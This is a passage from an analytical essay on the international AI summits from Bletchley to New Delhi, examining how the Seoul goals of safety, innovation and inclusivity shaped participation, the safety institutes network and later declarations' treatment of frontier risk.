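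The third test dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *International joint testing exercise*, published by the British institute, AISI, the members looked at cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Apart from cybersecurity, these subjects are milder than the weapons and self-copying models that the ministers had described. The members may have chosen them partly because weapons tests are hard to share. The Canadian institute has since advised evaluators to withhold details such as data sets on chemical and biological hazards.

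The United States, which co-led the pilot, is not listed as a participant in either later test. But it stayed in the network, and the Australian government records American representatives at a meeting of the network's directors in the summer of 2025.

By then two of the institutes had new names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. The American name replaced safety with innovation, but the new centre was still to test for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British change narrowed the agenda towards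 severe misuse. Both countries had also changed governments since the Seoul summit, which explains the new names at least as well as the three goals do.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and the minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress".

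The members' work changed less than the name. The leaders had asked in Seoul for common tests and compatible technical methods, and the members have kept working on both. By July 2026, when they met in Seoul again, they had completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and find out the most a model can do, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). All ten members remained, and they planned further guidance, particularly on agents.

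There are still signs of a drift away from risk. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists as unresolved whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are accounts of how what is being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluators do not always set out to measure risk. A network for measurement can reasonably leave the question open, though for a network of safety institutes the answer would fairly obviously have been yes. Its members can then produce excellent methods without ever having to say when a model is too dangerous to release.

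The scientific report has kept its subject and its name. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and the ministers in Seoul noted an interim version. The final version appeared in January 2025, followed by shorter updates, including one in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Two readings of the same results

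Supporters of the three goals can argue that the wider agenda took nothing away from frontier risk and may even have made agreement easier. The ministers gave each goal its own part of their statement, and more than half of the text in those parts is still about safety. The companies made detailed promises about severe risk, and the network's members have used inclusion to improve their tests. Governments that wanted paragraphs on education and access may have been more willing to accept detailed language on weapons and loss of control once those paragraphs were included.

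There is decent evidence that frontier risk lost little ground at Seoul, but very little that the three goals made agreement easier. Of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement, 25 had already endorsed a text about frontier risk, the Bletchley Declaration, without needing a wider agenda. China had also joined at Bletchley and took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but it is not among the 27. The ministers accepted more detail than governments had at Bletchley. A trade between the goals might have helped, but six months of technical work could explain it just as well.

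Sceptics can reply that the safety results came from Bletchley and from the British co-host, and so reveal little about the three goals. The history mostly supports the sceptics. The scientific report and the first two safety institutes date from around the Bletchley summit. In the first sentence of the UK government's copy of the annex, the leaders present their work as "following on from" that summit. Ritchie and colleagues, who consider the company commitments Seoul's most significant result, note that the commitments drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

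The two hosts also described the outcome differently. In the UK government's closing statement, Michelle Donelan called the agreements the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" and spoke about thresholds. Lee Jong Ho named the three goals and promised to share successful cases of low-power AI chips. The Asia Business Daily also put the chips in its headline, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. Each host seems to have brought its own subject, and the ministerial statement covered both.

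The sceptics' account explains where the work began better than why it continued. Governments often let a promise lapse after the first meeting, but at Seoul they carried this one forward. The network and nine of the twelve company frameworks came after the summit. South Korea helped by hosting and by announcing its own institute. All this could have happened without innovation and inclusivity as goals, but including them did not prevent it.

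If Bletchley supplied the momentum, a summit devoted to safety alone might have achieved more. Frontier risk most plausibly lost ground among the leaders, who left the threshold plan to their ministers and only took note of the company commitments, although costly limits on companies usually need a leader's support. President Yoon described the Bletchley agreement as ministerial, so by his account frontier risk was not demoted at Seoul. The leaders had a chance to raise it to their own level but used most of their text for other subjects.

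Drafts of the Ministerial Statement would help most in deciding between the two accounts. If an early draft had a firm commitment on thresholds that officials softened while adding paragraphs on innovation, that would be good evidence of dilution. If several governments instead rejected the wording on weapons until the paragraphs on education went in, the wider agenda would have helped secure agreement on that wording. Negotiators could say whether anyone made such a trade, and a detailed timetable would show how the leaders divided their session.

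Some evidence of this sort is public, though it does not settle much. One of the two ministerial discussions in the published programme was on safety, which suggests safety had about half of the ministers' agenda, but the programme does not show how long they spent on frontier models. A British negotiator co-wrote the Oxford memo of 2025, but it does not describe the bargaining. Governments seldom publish drafts of such texts, although a freedom of information request might get some of the British ones released.

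## Who was included: countries, China and civil society

Supporters expected a wider agenda to bring in more countries and more kinds of people and to give them a part in the decisions, as input legitimacy requires. If naming inclusivity as a goal made the summits more legitimate, the lists of participants should show some of the gain. The lists for Bletchley and Seoul give this claim little support, although they are easy to misread.

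### The signatures

The usual comparison is between the 28 countries and the EU that backed the Bletchley Declaration and the ten countries and the EU that backed the Seoul Declaration. On those figures, the number of countries fell by almost two-thirds, even though inclusivity was one of the Seoul summit's goals. The remaining ten were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. All are rich, and all except the United States itself are US partners. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

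This comparison matches the large group at Bletchley with the small group of leaders at Seoul. The UK government's record shows that the Seoul leaders' group had the same members as Bletchley's second-day session on model testing, so that session is the better comparison.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small group (leaders) | Ten countries and the EU; a chair's statement on testing | The same ten and the EU; the Seoul Declaration and its annex |
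| Large group | 28 countries and the EU; the Bletchley Declaration | 27 countries and the EU; the Seoul Ministerial Statement |

Both groups stayed about the same size, but the small group, instead of the large one, agreed the main text in Seoul. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed the declaration that set the summit's subject, while the small group dealt with testing. In Seoul, the small group named the three goals, and the ministers adopted them the next day as priorities "discussed on day 1". Seventeen of the 27 countries behind the ministers' text did not take part in the session that made inclusivity a goal. This is a more serious problem for the summit's legitimacy than the apparent fall from 28 countries to ten.

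In the large group, 25 countries appear on both the Bletchley and Seoul lists. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were added. Mexico is the only real newcomer, because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists New Zealand among the confirmed attendees at Bletchley. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, according to the UK government's copy. Ireland's absence probably matters little, because it belongs to the EU, which backed the statement.

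China's departure did the most to reduce the share of the world's population represented. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records British ministers saying, a week after Bletchley, that the governments behind that declaration represented a majority of the world's population. Neither Seoul text had the backing of countries with a majority. On rough population figures for 2024, counting every EU member, the countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement hold about 44 per cent of the world's people, and those behind the Seoul Declaration about 14 per cent.

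### Signing without attending

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists the governments at the ministers' session and those that adopted the statement. Nineteen governments attended, and all except China adopted the statement. Nine governments not on the attendance list also adopted it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

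The ministry calls its list "main participants", so it might be incomplete, but two other sources support it. The UK government's list for the whole summit adds only Italy, which took part in the leaders' session. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a story from the Korean agency Yonhap, also gives 19 countries.

Rwanda was the only African government at the ministers' session, and no Latin American government attended. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil had been on the list for the Bletchley summit. Mexico, the one newcomer among the signatories, seems to have signed without attending.

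In the Australian government's copy, the ministers say their statement is "based on the discussion" at the session, but a third of the countries behind it apparently did not take part in that discussion. Their officials may have negotiated the wording beforehand, as diplomats commonly do, so Kenya or Nigeria, for example, could still have influenced it. Without the drafts, nobody can tell whether a government helped negotiate the text or only agreed to a finished version.

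The ministers' session also included people below ministerial rank. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who met a German state secretary there, and Switzerland had planned to send an ambassador.

### China's part

The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session. Nam reported this the day before the summit, along with Beijing's confirmation that a ranking official would attend the ministers' session instead. Some accounts wrongly say that China "refrained" from signing the Seoul Declaration, when it had no opportunity to sign.

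According to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, an official from the Korean presidential office explained China's exclusion by saying that the invitation was "discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit". Taken literally, that group includes China, which attended the Bletchley summit and backed its declaration. The explanation works only if the official meant the smaller session on the second day. CSIS also reports that the Seoul hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list, under which China came only to the ministerial meeting.

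The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* makes the opposite mistake, saying that Chinese representatives signed the ministers' statement. The statement does not list China among its countries. A same-day report, MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), said China was present at the meetings but "not part of the agreements". The confusion may come partly from the number 28. Bletchley had 28 countries, including China, and some Korean reports also gave 28 for the ministers' statement, but they counted the EU as a country.

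The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session. China attended the ministers' session, but its name is missing from the ministers' statement. Chinese organisations also took part. The British list includes the technology company Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The developer Zhipu.ai signed the company commitments.

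Neither Beijing nor the hosts appear to have explained publicly why China is missing from the ministers' text. The research firm Trivium China titled its newsletter *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), which suggests that Beijing chose not to sign, but it is unclear whether the hosts asked it to. If they did, Beijing had a diplomatic reason to decline, because the ministers were building on a leaders' session that had excluded China. China may also have disliked something in the detailed passages on testing and thresholds, which went further than Bletchley's.

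China's missing signature matters most for frontier risk, because China has some of the leading developers. Being left out of the leaders' session is more likely to have deterred China than the inclusivity goal, though this is only an inference. The goal was probably not an obstacle, because Beijing had already accepted Bletchley's language on inclusion and the digital divide. RTHK (2025) reported that in Paris the following February, China also signed a statement calling for inclusive AI that the United States and Britain did not sign.

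### What the low turnout can show

Several journalists judged the Seoul summit by its size. Semafor ran a headline about waning interest in safety and quoted Chris Stokel-Walker of Fast Company, who thought the absences suggested that the movement towards a global agreement on AI was "faltering". Three weeks earlier, Reuters had listed people and governments who were staying away, in a story that Daily Sabah published as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024).

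The organisers had chosen a small event long before the leaders adopted the three goals, which is a problem for this reading. In a statement on 9 November 2023, British ministers told the UK Parliament that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would hold the next one in person. The leaders met by video for ninety minutes on a Tuesday evening, and the ministers' session lasted three hours and twenty minutes, according to the schedule in Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Fewer people will travel to Seoul for a short meeting between two larger summits, whatever is on the agenda.

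The absentees' own reasons, as reported by Reuters, fit this explanation, and none had to do with innovation or inclusivity. In late April, Brazil was still considering its invitation because it was hosting a G20 event the week of the summit. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said it was concentrating on Paris. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had an injury that made flying difficult. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend, but Canada took part in both sessions.

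Low turnout would not necessarily mean that governments had lost interest in safety. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to Bletchley's agenda, so a government that stayed away because of the agenda might have lost interest in safety, had no interest in the new goals, or objected that they diluted the focus on safety. Separating these explanations would require two otherwise similar summits, one with all three goals and one with safety alone. The later summits do not help much, because they were full in-person events with different hosts and far more publicity.

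According to the UK government's programme, the ministers' session "includes representatives from 30 countries", but only 19 came. The planners already knew the format when they wrote this, so the format does not explain the gap. The 30 may be the report's partners rather than the expected guests, because the programme describes them as countries taking part in the scientific report on AI safety.

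### Inclusive in name only?

Supporters of the three goals and critics who complain of dilution both tend to assume that Seoul became more inclusive, and disagree about whether that was worthwhile. A third group thinks Seoul did not become more inclusive. If they are right, the summits may have devoted attention to inclusivity without gaining the legitimacy it was supposed to bring.

Six Korean civil society groups made this case on 20 May 2024, the day before the leaders met. They included digital rights organisations, a campaign for free healthcare, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and Minbyun, an association of lawyers. Their joint statement, in Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024), calls for robust international norms to protect people from AI's dangers.

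The six groups welcomed the summit's purpose but objected to how the hosts were running it. They said the official website did not properly show how the summit would work or which stakeholders were taking part, and that organisations critical of the Korean government's AI policy "were not even invited". They argued that the public would find it hard to trust norms produced this way. Their argument is close to Schmidt's idea of throughput legitimacy.

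The science minister, Lee Jong Ho, had said the summit would look for ways to share AI's benefits and close the gap between those who have access and those who don't. The groups replied that developing countries and marginalised people should count "as actors in the governance of AI, not just as beneficiaries or consumers". They wanted all countries to discuss the norms as equals in an open forum rather than in "an elite club of a few developed countries".

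The Korean version is blunter than the English one. In English, the hosts "inadvertently" undermined the value of inclusion, but in Korean they damaged it from the start. The Korean word for "beneficiaries" is also closer to "objects of charity".

These groups wanted stronger safety rules as well as more inclusion. They criticised the Korean science ministry for wanting to stop the abuse of deepfakes while leaving penalties out of its AI bill because it feared excessive regulation might hold back the industry. They called for binding rules in Korea and international rules that companies could not evade. They thought the government was using innovation as a reason to weaken safety, which is also what the sceptics fear about the three goals.

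The attendance lists support much of the complaint. The table counts organisations, not people. Its count of governments at Bletchley includes Britain, the host, which the British list leaves out.

| Listed participants | Bletchley | Seoul | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 | −29% |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 | −57% |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | −55% |
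| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 | −80% |

The Seoul event was smaller than Bletchley, and academic and civil society bodies lost a much larger share of their seats than companies did. They went from slightly outnumbering companies at Bletchley to being outnumbered two to one in Seoul. The categories are a little loose. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi is listed as an academic body at Bletchley and a company in Seoul, but classifying it the same way at both would not change the result.

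Only two of the nine bodies at Seoul were Korean, and both were universities: Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Bletchley had a narrower agenda than Seoul, but it invited more of the people who thought that agenda too narrow. Groups known for work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, attended Bletchley but not Seoul. The same was true of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

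Some of the missing groups may have declined, as Mozilla did. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also wrote that "many others from academia and civil society" joined the ministers' session, but there can't have been very many, since the Asia Business Daily counted 22 people there from companies, academia and civil society combined.

Neither summit listed a trade union among its participants. The absence was conspicuous in Seoul, where ministers discussed AI's effects on the labour market and then wrote about retraining workers and reducing "the burden on employees". Company executives attended that discussion, but no organisation representing employees did.

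Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the same complaint about unions and civil society after the summit, although his own institute was one of the nine bodies in Seoul. The hosts therefore did not exclude every critic. Davies told Computer Weekly that the problem extended to the new safety institutes, where civil society had little contact with the leadership and little presence on boards that could set priorities. Access to the institutes may matter more than places at a two-day meeting, because an institute's board decides year after year which dangers its staff test for.

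Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data added in the same article that including more participants might not bring in new ideas. He argued that technology companies shape academic research through funding and through computing power that only they have, and that the institutes then recruit from the same narrow pool. Invited academics may therefore be less independent of the companies than they appear.

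### Sharing benefits and sharing decisions

The Korean groups' distinction between beneficiaries and actors separates two meanings of "inclusivity", sharing in the benefits of AI and sharing in decisions about it. A government that receives a free AI model for its clinics, translated into the local language, shares in the benefits, but what it receives depends on what the provider is willing to offer. It gains some control over the offer if it can help determine what tests the model must pass in that language, or refuse the model until it has passed them.

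The hosts mostly linked inclusivity to AI's benefits. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* explains it as sharing AI's opportunities and benefits fairly. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres applied the idea to governance itself, calling for "inclusive global governance tools", China Daily reported.

The Seoul texts can be sorted by this distinction. The table covers the passages on inclusivity in the Declaration and the ministers' statement.

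| Passage | What it offers | Benefits or decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, paragraph 5 | Narrower digital divides; AI for the UN's development goals | Benefits |
| Declaration, paragraph 6 | Social, cultural, linguistic and gender diversity in AI | Benefits, mainly through products that suit more people |
| Declaration, paragraph 7 | A wide range of stakeholders in "conversations around AI governance" | A voice, but no share in decisions |
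| Ministers, paragraph 3.1 | Equitable sharing of benefits, including with vulnerable groups | Benefits |
| Ministers, paragraph 3.2 | Education, joint research and training, so that developing countries can design AI | Benefits, of a kind that could later help a country take part in decisions |
| Ministers, paragraph 3.3 | Developing countries' participation in "joint efforts and discussions" | A voice, mostly on development |

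Paragraph 3.3, in which the ministers seek "inclusive governance approaches", comes closest to what the Korean groups wanted. But the ministers want to discuss the Sustainable Development Goals and "global common interests", and they do not mention giving developing countries a role in deciding how dangerous a frontier model may be. No passage in the table gives anyone a vote or the right to see a draft or get an answer.

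The ministers made their best offer to share decisions in the section on safety. In paragraph 1.2 they acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds for severe risk "in partnership with the private sector, civil society, academia and the international community". Helping to set a threshold means taking part in a real decision. The plan at the end of their statement kept companies, civil society and academia but left out "the international community". The omission may only be loose drafting, but it removed the words that a country outside the group could have cited.

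The leaders were even more selective about safety science. In the annex, they wanted its benefits "shared equitably around the globe", but they planned for the network doing the work to be "among key partners". Kenya's membership in the network that followed partly corrects this imbalance.

### The hosts' best reply

The hosts can answer that the critics judge the whole process by one small part of it. The AI Global Forum, held the same day, included a wider group, and anyone could watch its afternoon expert sessions on YouTube. Almost as many countries backed the ministers' text as backed the Bletchley Declaration. The promise in paragraph 7 of the UK Government's text was about the future, so the leaders could not be expected to have kept it the day they made it.

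Defenders of the small group can also argue that somebody has to write a first draft. According to the presidential office's briefing, governments were still negotiating the wording of the leaders' declaration on 20 May, the day before they adopted it. With dozens more governments and a hundred organisations involved, there might have been no text at all, or one with even less in it. The ten countries and the EU were a sensible group to start a network for testing models, because they had worked together at Bletchley and several of them were building safety institutes.

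This last argument is good for the annex but weaker for the Declaration. Testing frontier models takes technical staff, access to the companies and a good deal of trust that secrets will be kept, which few countries had. A country needs none of these to decide whether inclusivity should be a goal of AI governance, and the countries with the least access to AI had the most direct interest in what "inclusivity" would mean. The ministers' statement also shows that 27 countries could agree on the three goals, though they may have agreed so quickly because a smaller group had already settled the wording.

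A livestream partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not the complaint about who gets to take part, because viewers cannot object to wording before governments adopt it.

Paragraph 7 is therefore the hosts' strongest point. Outsiders could check it at the next summit by asking whether the organisers invited groups like the six in Korea, whether countries beyond the ten helped choose the goals, and whether those groups or countries saw a draft while there was still time to change it.

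## Did Seoul begin the turn away from safety at later summits?

Sceptics expected later summits to drop frontier risk from their main programmes, and the Paris and New Delhi summits did. They also expected hosts to justify the change by citing the other two goals, innovation and inclusivity. The evidence for this is weaker, because neither summit's declaration repeats the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and French officials were already describing a wider agenda in the week of the Seoul summit.

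### Paris put access first

In February 2025, governments meeting in Paris adopted a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six main priorities. The first is to make AI accessible to reduce digital divides. The second is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Innovation comes third, followed by jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

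All three Seoul goals are on that list, but with different emphasis. Inclusion moved to the front and into the title. Innovation remained a separate item, with the added aim of "avoiding market concentration". The Korean charter of 2023 had covered monopolies, but the Seoul leaders had left them out. Safety, which the Seoul leaders had always listed first among the goals, became the fifth of seven adjectives.

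The signatories listed actions to advance their priorities, but no comparable action on safety. They had launched a platform for public-interest AI and opened a discussion of AI's energy use, and they wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The Paris signatories did write one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The Seoul leaders had used the same neutral verb, so the leaders at neither summit endorsed the companies' promises. The only danger the Paris signatories named was the risk to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. They did not mention frontier AI, weapons or loss of control.

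The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Laura Caroli counts 61 signatories in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, one more than the list. China signed, and its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, spoke in Paris about working with other countries to promote development and safeguard security. Eight of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration also signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the leading frontier developers are based, did not.

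### Two refusals for opposite reasons

The British government cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. A spokesperson told the Financial Times, in a comment that Caroli quotes, that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". This complaint was close to the sceptics' view that the summit had widened its agenda and neglected the most difficult questions.

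The United States had almost the opposite objection. Caroli writes that it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he warned against regulation that would slow the technology down. Caroli thinks the Trump administration clearly agreed with President Macron on playing down risk and emphasising opportunity. If so, the United States objected to the inclusion goal but not to the turn away from safety.

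By the Paris summit, innovation and inclusivity no longer had the same supporters. This matters for the case against the Seoul Declaration because critics usually treat the two goals as a single addition. The United States wanted innovation without inclusivity, and the United Kingdom wanted more attention to security. Neither signed the Paris statement, which was built around inclusion.

In his commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The final text refers to UN bodies several times and makes the environment a priority, but it does not mention existential risk. The French hosts may have given way on that one demand, or they may never have meant to include existential risk, since the draft that leaked on the first morning made, in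 Ó hÉigeartaigh's words, "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims".

### Was frontier risk "excised" in Paris?

Ó hÉigeartaigh said that discussions of risk at the Paris summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". RUSI published this as his personal view, though people often attribute it to the institute.

His evidence is mostly about where safety was discussed. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats and company safety frameworks hastily arranged their own events in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier, was discussed in a back room. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He adds that discussion of present harms was also "notably muted", so attention had not simply shifted to them from existential risk.

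Caroli's account supports him on the official programme. She writes that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the summit's documents and that leaders played it down in their speeches. Her claim about the documents is a little too strong, because the statement has a paragraph on trust and safety. But "excised" is a fair word for frontier risk, which that paragraph does not address.

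Around 100 side events ran over about ten days in Paris, and some focused on loss of human control. Caroli describes industry and investors at one summit and everyone else at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Ministers, who could have acted on what they heard at the second, were mostly at the first.

This arrangement hurt the company frameworks most. In Seoul, the companies had agreed to publish them by the Paris summit, and many did. But according to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the official event. Instead, they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. The Seoul commitments got companies to publish, but the governments that had set up the summit did not use it to examine whether the frameworks were any good.

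Some safety advocates had given up on the statement before the leaders signed it. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The 2023 open letter had used the same words about Bletchley, for the opposite reason.

### New Delhi dropped two of the three words

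A year later, the governments in New Delhi organised their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. The full text is in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Its body covers, in order, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and a final pillar on resilience, innovation and efficiency.

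The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier" or, more surprisingly, "inclusive" or "inclusivity". Innovation is the only one of the three Seoul goals it mentions by name. Most of the text is about inclusion in the sense of sharing benefits, through affordable access, connectivity and training, but no passage offers poorer countries a part in deciding how to govern the most capable systems.

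The third pillar comes closest to safety. India had set up a working group on "safe and trusted AI", but the pillar's heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The governments say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and give a lukewarm welcome to the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. A safety institute could use such a collection, but the governments do not specify here which dangers to test for.

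The rest of the declaration is almost as cautious. The governments "take note of" initiatives six times, including a charter on spreading AI, a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers and a playbook on infrastructure. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text. In New Delhi, the language on inclusion became weaker along with the language on safety. At Seoul, the ministers had at least been "committed" to their plans on education and access.

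The companies also made promises in New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports a set of voluntary "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments", the first of which concerns how people use AI in the real world. The name resembles that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, with "Impact" in place of "Safety". Data on how people use AI could help governments plan for changes in employment, but it can't replace a promise not to release a model above a stated level of risk.

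News reports give different but consistent totals for the endorsements. On 21 February 2026 the total was 88, including international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. The embassy's list has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Two of the 91 endorsers are organisations, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD, so the final total is 89 countries and two organisations.

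| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | One of seven qualities in the second priority, and a short paragraph | Word absent; "secure and trusted AI" is the third pillar |
| Innovation | Third priority | Part of the seventh pillar |
| Inclusivity | First priority, and in the title | Word absent; access to AI resources is the first pillar |
| Frontier risk | Not mentioned, though signatories "note" the earlier company commitments | Not mentioned |
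| Seoul summit | Commended for cooperation on safety | Not mentioned |
| Endorsements | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| United States | Refused, reportedly over inclusivity, diversity, the environment and multilateralism | Endorsed; no reasons in the text |
| United Kingdom | Refused, citing governance and national security | Endorsed; no reasons in the text |
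| China | Signed | Endorsed; no reasons in the text |

The differences between the Paris and New Delhi declarations help explain the American change of mind. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN, diversity or inclusivity, and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency. It also promises to respect "national sovereignty". Washington had reportedly objected on these points in Paris. The changes made the text easier for the Trump administration to accept, though that doesn't prove the drafters made them for that reason.

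The British endorsement is harder to explain. In Paris the UK had wanted the declaration to address more difficult questions about national security, and the New Delhi text covers that subject even less. Perhaps the British government had decided to pursue security through its own institute and the testing network, and no longer expected much from a summit declaration. Refusing a second time would also have set the UK apart from Washington and almost every European government.

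### How the hosts defended the change

The French organisers defended their agenda by citing their consultations. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they say they involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. According to the kit, respondents around the world said they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted to take part in its design and governance.

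This is very close to what the six Korean civil society groups had demanded before the Seoul summit, that people count as actors and not just as beneficiaries. On numbers alone, Paris did far more than Seoul to keep the promise in paragraph 7 of the Seoul Declaration to include a wide range of stakeholders. But the figure of 800 combines companies with civil society, so it is less informative than it looks.

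The organisers also wanted to "demystify" AI, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". A supporter can read this as a wish to talk about clinics and schools that already use AI. When Ó hÉigeartaigh heard the same theme in the hall, he took it as a way of dismissing extreme risks. Each reading is probably right about some of the people involved.

Developing countries had a more pressing reason to support the new agenda. In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold". He warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit with Macron, called there for everyone to have access to AI, especially in the Global South.

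India put wider access to AI at the centre of its own summit. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that everyone had accepted the idea of democratising AI resources so that the technology "can reach everyone in society", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). If a government's researchers cannot get enough computing power, a summit about restraining the most advanced models deals with somebody else's problem, and that government can reasonably want its own problem on the agenda.

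The ministers in Seoul had set no budgets for inclusion, but in Paris the French government announced Current AI, a foundation with $400 million to support public goods such as open data sets and tools. Several developing countries backed it, including India, Kenya and Nigeria.

These are good reasons to discuss access, but neither the press kit nor Vaishnaw's remarks explain why a Paris or New Delhi text could not also have included a paragraph on frontier risks such as weapons and loss of control. The ministers in Seoul had included a long section on safety in the same statement as their plans for innovation and inclusivity. The Indian organiser Abhishek Singh did give a reason for the omission, which was that the worst had not happened since Bletchley, but he was playing down the danger, not arguing that inclusion left no room to discuss it.

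### Did the Seoul wording cause the change?

The best argument for a link with Seoul is that the Declaration gave later hosts a precedent to cite. Leaders of ten countries, including France, and the EU had agreed that safety was one of three goals and that the summits existed to advance all of them. They had also stopped calling the meetings "AI Safety Summits". If critics had complained that a summit on investment and culture betrayed the purpose of the series, French officials could have answered that everyone had agreed to change that purpose nine months earlier.

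There is little sign that governments at later summits used Seoul's three goals to justify a turn away from safety. If they had, one would expect them to cite the goals. The Paris signatories mentioned Seoul once, praising it for cooperation on safety, and did not cite it as a precedent for innovation or inclusion. Their list of existing initiatives included the UN resolutions, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, among others, but not the Seoul Declaration. The New Delhi governments did not mention any earlier summit.

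The Australian government describes the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This is the clearest official claim of a connection, but it links Paris to Bletchley as much as to Seoul. Australia was also one of sixty signatories, and it made the claim after the summit.

The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that Seoul began the turn. In its briefing on the Seoul summit, CSIS reported that the French had already named their event the "AI Action Summit" and that safety would be only one of its five topics. A plan that existed by May 2024 can hardly have resulted from wording that leaders adopted on 21 May. The French plans may even have influenced the Seoul text. France helped to adopt it while planning a broad summit of its own, and had good reason to favour a description of the series that would fit those plans. Records of the negotiations could show whether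 French officials asked for this, but nobody has published them.

Hosts also had domestic reasons to promote investment. Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund. Nolan described the New Delhi week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". These announcements fit the argument from substitution, but the hosts' desire for investment is enough to explain them without the Seoul Declaration.

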